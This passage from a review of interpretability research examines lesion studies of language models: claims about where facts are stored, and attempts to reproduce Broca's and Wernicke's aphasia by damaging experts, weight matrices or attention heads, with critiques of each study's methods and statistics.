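More experiments could settle some of these disagreements by testing whether the neurons Balogh studied behave the same way in other layers, whether the experts Bandarkar and colleagues studied matter for new translations, and whether models in normal operation use the second paths Hochman and colleagues described. The answers may differ between models.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. Meng and colleagues regard "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as two associations that a model stores separately, so an edit to one needn't change the other. Niu and colleagues hold that someone who knows the first also knows the second, and that whatever ROME changes therefore isn't knowledge. Both expect the reversed statement to survive the edit, but they disagree about whether the edited association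 counts as a fact. The failure with "tooth pain" is harder to explain this way, because the edited statement keeps its direction and meaning.

Researchers also use "stored" for two relations between weights and answers. In the weaker sense, a model stores a fact in certain weights if it can't give the answer without them. By that standard, the super weight in Llama-7B would store a large part of the model's knowledge, although the activation it produces is nearly the same for every text. In the stronger sense, the weights must contain the information that makes the answer "German" rather than "French". Lesions can directly establish storage only in the weaker sense. Bandarkar and colleagues accept this limit and write that their experts may support a step in retrieving a fact without storing it.

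Studies have used "one place" to mean four neurons, 600,000 scattered weights, or 20 experts with 350 million parameters. Readers can judge a claim of local storage much more easily if they know how many weights are involved and how many other facts depend on them.

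## Testing whether language functions can be damaged separately

Broader functions such as grammar and word meaning may have a fixed place in a model even if single facts do not. Neurologists have long asked whether these functions have fixed places in the brain. Much of their evidence comes from aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by a stroke.

People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort in short phrases and often leave out function words and word endings, but they understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little, use wrong words and sounds, and understand others poorly. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) quote two patients explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The patient with Broca's aphasia said "The the bread. Jams. Peanut butter," and the patient with Wernicke's aphasia said "She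 gets breasted food."

A right-or-wrong score would hide the difference between these two patients. The first still has the relevant words but can't build sentences from them, while the second produces sentences that make no sense. If separate lesions in a language model reliably reproduced each kind of error, they would form a double dissociation. But the types are rough categories, and patients with the same diagnosis differ a lot, so Roll and colleagues compare individual symptoms.

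### Damaging experts and retraining the others

Wang, Sun and colleagues lesioned OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 layers of 64 experts. They overwrote an expert's weights with random numbers instead of zeroing them, because injured brain tissue often stays active without working properly. They damaged each of the 1,024 experts in turn and ran two tests. The meaning test measured how well the model's similarity scores for pairs of sentences correlated with people's ratings. In the grammar test, the model had to identify which of two sentences was grammatical, so guessing scores 50 percent.

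Damaging a single expert usually had only a small effect. Damaging any one of 1,020 experts lowered the grammar score at least slightly, which suggests that grammar is not confined to a few experts. Four experts were among the 15 that mattered most for each test, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. The researchers left these four out of their larger lesions.

The researchers then damaged roughly a tenth of all the experts at once. They chose the experts that mattered most for meaning to imitate Wernicke's aphasia, and those that mattered most for grammar to imitate Broca's. When asked about the sandwich, the model with damaged meaning experts wrote about "the process of a process", and the model with damaged grammar experts repeated "classic" five times before "peanut butter and jelly sandwich".

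These examples are weak evidence that the lesions separated two functions. The researchers report each lesion's effect only on the test they had used to choose it, so the "grammar" lesion may have harmed meaning just as much. They also report no random lesions for comparison, and losing a tenth of the experts might disrupt almost any function.

To imitate rehabilitation, the researchers froze the damaged experts and retrained the rest of the model on either everyday conversations or part of the relevant test collection.

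| Test | Intact | Damaged | Retrained on conversations | Retrained on test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning (correlation) | 0.569 | 0.089 | 0.210 | 0.619 |
| Grammar (accuracy) | 75.4% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 98.9% |

Retraining on conversations restored 25 percent of the loss in the meaning score and 44 percent of the loss in the grammar score. Wang and colleagues summarize this as a recovery of more than 40 percent, which is true only of grammar. Retraining on test material raised both scores above those of the intact model, even though the final questions were new. A model can't recover more than it lost, so at least part of this gain is new learning. Retraining the intact model the same way would have shown how much.

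### Targeted and random lesions

Largely the same group added random lesions in January 2026, in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues). They fine-tuned one copy of OLMoE on transcripts of people with Broca's aphasia and another on transcripts of people with Wernicke's. They ranked the experts by the size of weight times gradient during this training, then damaged the top 0.5 to 2 percent (about 20 experts at 2 percent) in the original model. They did the same with groups of feed-forward neurons in OLMo, a similar model without experts.

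They scored the damaged models on a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test of speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. Totals range from 0 to 100, and a total below 93.8 counts as aphasia. Random lesions lowered the total, but targeted lesions of the same size lowered it more. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more harm than the Broca lesions as the damage grew, while in OLMo the two did about equal harm.

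The random lesions show that the choice of experts mattered, but the chosen experts may be unrelated to aphasia. Experts with large weights and gradients on patients' speech may be important for all speech. A closer control would damage the experts that rank highest on healthy people's transcripts.

The clinical total is also a poor measure of the type of aphasia because it reflects severity. A difference in scores between the Wernicke and Broca lesions means only that one did more harm. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so a model that lost about one point could be classed as aphasic.

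The evidence about the type of error consists mainly of answers to "How are you today?" After the Broca lesion, OLMoE answered "Yes". After the Wernicke lesion, OLMo answered "You are not an AI model." The researchers also trained a classifier to tell the two types of speech apart, and it assigned 80 to 95 percent of outputs to the intended type. But those outputs came from the fine-tuned copies, which had learned to imitate patients, not from the lesioned models.

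### Symptoms after 2,528 lesions

Roll and colleagues damaged one matrix at a time in every layer of five models with about a billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They did not search for lesions that resemble a disorder. Under the 2,528 lesions, the models produced 112,426 responses to 20 prompts, which asked them to write short texts, repeat phrases, and answer questions about words and sentences.

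Gemini scored responses for 21 symptoms, and a lesion's profile lists the percentage of responses that showed each one. The distance between two profiles is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their percentages. If two profiles differ by 3 points on one symptom and 4 on another, and match on the rest, they are 5 points apart.

Some of the failures were easy to tell apart. When asked to describe a boy pushing a girl, Gemma normally invented a short scene. Zeroing a key matrix in a middle layer made it repeat "The boy is pushing the girl." Zeroing the first layer's gate matrix made it write "the" over and over. Zeroing an up matrix made it write "She has a thing. The boy has a thing."

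On average, the difference between attention and feed-forward damage was much smaller. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8 percent of responses after attention damage and 59.4 percent after feed-forward damage. The average profiles were 3.73 points apart (95 percent confidence interval, 2.45 to 5.66). Zeroing the matrices completely increased the distance to 8.05 points (interval, 4.45 to 14.46).

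Unclear meaning was 2.7 points more common after feed-forward damage, and this difference alone accounts for about half of the squared distance. The eight largest differences that Roll and colleagues list are all symptoms that were more common after feed-forward damage. Together they make up nearly the whole distance, so no symptom can be more than about 0.7 points more common after attention damage. False starts, a fluency symptom, were a full point more common after feed-forward damage. Roll and colleagues' claim that attention damage disproportionately affects phonology (the sounds of words) and fluency can therefore be true only in relative terms.

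The difference is small, but it had the same direction in all five models and for 18 of the 20 prompts. It remained when Roll and colleagues matched the lesions by the number of symptoms they caused. It is less certain whether the difference holds for language models in general, because five models from three families are a small sample. A significance test that treats each model as one observation gives a p-value of 0.09.

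Unclear meaning and invented words were most common after damage to the first half of the layers. Missing function words and short, simplified sentences peaked after damage to the very first layers. Sound errors and false starts peaked after damage about 60 percent of the way through the layers, and damage beyond about 70 percent had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that early layers handle meaning and grammar while later layers put the result into words.

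They acknowledge that this explanation is speculative. They scaled each symptom to its own maximum, which shows where it peaks but not how rare it is. A typical phonological symptom appeared in only 0.2 percent of responses, or about 225 in the whole study, so a few dozen responses could move its peak. Damage to early layers also passes through more subsequent layers, which may be enough to explain why it does more harm.

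At the larger scale of 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and damaging pairs of matrices also had little effect. When Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once, zeroing a quarter of the feed-forward gate weights made 41 percent of responses repetitive, compared with 2 percent after similar damage to the attention key matrices. A contrast between attention and feed-forward damage reappears here, but the test covers few conditions, and repetition depends heavily on the method used to select each word.

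Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 human responses from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews, in the same way. There were 1,000 responses for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy speakers. The table shows the average rate of each symptom, in percent.

| Kind of symptom | Human speakers | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic, such as unclear meaning | 17.6 | 4.4 |
| Syntactic, such as missing function words | 18.5 | 1.1 |
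| Fluency, such as false starts | 13.9 | 1.4 |
| Phonological, such as sound errors | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Other: repetition, stock phrases, off-topic replies | 15.1 | 32.3 |

Trouble finding words, one of the most typical symptoms of aphasia, appeared in 22.2 percent of the human responses but only 0.3 percent of the models'. In a sample that speech-language pathologists had labeled by hand, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in patients' speech, compared with three in the models' output. Fifty of the 306 human texts met the definition of a classical type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did.

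The lesions don't cause all of this mismatch. Intact models repeat themselves and drift off topic almost as often under the same settings, so the last row mostly shows how these models normally behave. False starts are a feature of speech, so they are less likely in the writing that models produce. The absence of clusters is harder to dismiss, because even a model with many symptoms didn't combine them as patients do.

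### Searching for heads that produce a chosen type

In October 2026, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* described a search for attention heads that, when switched off, make a model sound like a patient with a particular type of aphasia. The researchers judged the results with a classifier trained on 2,584 transcripts of people telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich.

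A classifier trained only on human speech must assign every text to a category of human speech. If a damaged model writes a page of brackets, the classifier may label it Wernicke's aphasia, and a search that relies on the classifier will then find more lesions that produce brackets. Experts found such gibberish in the output of earlier lesion methods. The researchers therefore added 259 examples of it as a separate class, alongside healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, and a class that combines two milder types.

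To find a lesion that produces Broca-like speech, for example, the search works as follows:

1. Switch off each head alone, have the model tell the story, and rank the heads by the probability of Broca's aphasia that the classifier gives the result.
2. Switch off the top head, then the top two, the top three and so on, until the probability exceeds 50 percent.
3. Switch heads back on, one at a time or in batches, as long as the probability stays above 50 percent. Stop when restoring any single head would lower it to 50 percent or less.

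For Cinderella, the researchers also asked the damaged model whether it knew the story, and rejected the lesion if it said no.

The search covered seven models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia), or 42 settings in all. The table compares the search with other methods.

| Method | Successes out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Zeroing weights, guided by similarity to patients' speech | 2 |
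| Training a mask over heads on patients' speech | 10 |
| Sampling whole sets of heads, guided by the classifier | 23 |
| Zeroing weights, guided by the classifier | 25 |
| The three-step search over heads | 38 |

With four newer Qwen models included, the three-step search succeeded in 54 of 66 settings. The classifier is also used to determine success, which favors the methods it guides. But human experts agreed with its label for 90 percent of the damaged models' answers, so the search wasn't merely exploiting the classifier's flaws.

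The answers are less impressive than the success rate. With 101 heads switched off, one Llama model's Cinderella story became "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The classifier gave this an 89 percent probability of being Broca's aphasia. Eleven of the 38 successful answers had fewer than 100 characters, which is very little text for a diagnosis. The classifier is also weakest on Wernicke's aphasia, recognizing only 38 percent of cases among human transcripts with no duplicate in its training data.

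When the damaged models were given other prompts, the lesions still harmed their language, reducing the typical number of correct answers to 15 short comprehension and repetition questions from 8.5 to 4. But the most important result is that the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type of speech in only 1 of 184 other answers. A lesion that disabled a function such as sentence-building should have similar effects whether the model describes a sandwich or a vacation. These lesions evidently cause general damage, and the search finds a version of it that happens to produce the intended type of speech in one answer.

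For most of the heads in a typical lesion, restoring that head alone also removed the target label, but the classifier labeled 80 percent of the resulting answers gibberish and only 13 percent healthy speech. The label is lost this easily partly because the third step stops just above the 50 percent line. The results also mean that the minimal sets of heads found by the search aren't switches for a language function.

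The models can produce recognizable types of patients' speech. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations when it processed transcripts from patients and from healthy speakers, then added this difference to its activations as it generated text. The classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 after lesions in the same models. Adding the difference damages no parameters. The result shows that the models represent something about how patients speak, which they could have learned from text, but it doesn't show that separate parts of a model produce grammar and meaning.

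The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task typically shared 54 percent of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the total overlap was three times what chance would produce. The researchers conclude that the functions are entangled.

The procedure probably exaggerates this overlap. In one Llama model, 1,305 of the 1,600 heads could each be switched off alone without changing the Cinderella story. These heads tie in the ranking, and the search adds them in order from the first layer upward, whatever the target, so two searches that run out of useful heads will add many of the same ones. Any head whose loss makes a story sound less healthy can also raise the probability of both types, so both searches may rank it highly.

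### Naming the same pictures

Yang and colleagues asked whether a damaged model has trouble with the same words as people with aphasia. They compared picture naming by the model LLaVA with that of 88 people who had aphasia after a stroke. The patients named 175 pictures in repeated sessions, giving about 165,000 responses. The model made roughly 37 million attempts, with noise added to the weights of one layer at a time.

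A classifier sorted the responses into eight categories. For a picture of a cat, "dog" is a semantic error, "mat" is a formal error (a real word that sounds similar), and "rat" is a mixed error (similar in both meaning and sound). The other categories are correct answers, unrelated words, nonwords that resemble the target, nonwords that don't (neologisms), and no response.

LLaVA chooses among words and word fragments but has no stage that assembles speech sounds. If people have such a stage, damage to it should cause errors that the model can't reproduce. Yang and colleagues therefore began by predicting that patients and the model would give correct answers and make semantic, mixed and unrelated errors on the same pictures, but not formal errors or neologisms. They made no prediction about nonwords or missing responses.

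For each category, they calculated how often it occurred on each picture, then correlated the patients' 175 rates with the model's.

| Category | Prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | match | 0.50 |
| Unrelated | match | 0.44 |
| No response | open | 0.42 |
| Mixed | match | 0.41 |
| Nonword | open | 0.35 |
| Semantic | match | 0.32 |
| Formal | no match | 0.11 |
| Neologism | no match | 0.08 |

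As predicted, the first six correlations were statistically significant and the last two were not. The six matching categories are correct answers and five types of error. Rarity doesn't explain the low correlation for formal errors, since they were more common than semantic errors.

The prediction was less risky than it looks, because the group had already found in an earlier study of the same model that formal errors did not appear in realistic proportions. The contrast is also not absolute, since the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27 when layer 19 was damaged, which would remain significant after correcting for the choice among 40 layers.

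A simpler explanation for most of the matches is that some pictures are harder than others for both the patients and the model. Suppose patients fail on 20 percent of attempts at one picture and 60 percent at another, while the model fails on 10 and 50 percent. If a tenth of the failures on each picture are unrelated words, the patients' rates of unrelated errors are 2 and 6 percent and the model's are 1 and 5 percent. The rates rise together only because both systems fail more often on the second picture. "Stethoscope" and "microscope" were hard for both the patients and the model.

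Difficulty might even explain the two categories that didn't match. A formal error requires a similar-sounding word. Short words such as "cat" have many, while "stethoscope" has almost none, so patients' formal errors don't necessarily become more common as pictures get harder. Word rarity, or the age at which children learn each word, might therefore match the same six categories and fail to match the same two. Yang and colleagues report no such comparison. They attribute the match for nonwords to shared difficulty, and the same reasoning could apply to the other errors. A better test would compare each error's share of all failures on a picture instead of its overall rate.

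When patients and the model failed on the same picture, they usually made different errors. Leaving aside missing responses, the patients' most common error on a picture was never the model's most common error. Yang and colleagues see this as further evidence that the model lacks a stage for speech sounds. The model tended to match severely affected patients better than mild cases, since the quality of the match had a correlation of −0.75 with a clinical score that is higher in milder cases. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that severely affected patients were hard to match because they make so many sound errors.

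The result also depends on the software. When the researchers ran the same LLaVA model through a second program, built for comparing different models, only one or two categories matched instead of six. Four other models with 7 billion parameters had correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 for correct answers, but each figure is the best of up to about 3,000 combinations of layer and noise. If those combinations were independent, chance alone would produce a best correlation of about 0.27. They aren't, so the chance figure is lower, but the reported p-values don't account for selecting the best combination.

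### What counts as resemblance

Roll and colleagues and the other researchers disagree partly about which lesions to compare with patients. An average over 2,528 lesions includes many that had almost no effect, whereas everyone diagnosed with aphasia has an injury that affected language. Picking the single lesion that looks most like a patient has the opposite bias. When Roll and colleagues searched for lesions that resembled particular groups of patients, they also found some.

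A fair comparison would choose lesions using half the prompts and compare them with patients on the other half. The head search comes closest, and its result of 1 in 184 supports Roll and colleagues.

Differences in text-generation settings alone can also lead two studies to disagree about whether damaged models sound human. Roll and colleagues used no repetition penalty in their main experiment, and repetition was one of the largest differences between the models and patients. The head search used a strong penalty because, without it, several intact models produced Cinderella stories that the classifier labeled as gibberish.

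As with GPT-D, a search through many lesions can find one that produces the target output, even if the output's cause in the model differs from its cause in the disease. One way to measure this problem would be to run the head search for a style unrelated to brain damage, such as legal prose or a small child's storytelling. If the search succeeded about as often, its success with aphasia would be weak evidence of how models organize language.

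It is easier to test in models than in patients whether one language function can be lost while another is kept. None of these studies reports a double dissociation between grammar and word meaning on new questions. The 2025 experiment already has one set of experts chosen for grammar and another chosen for meaning, so an easy first step would be to give both tests to both damaged models.
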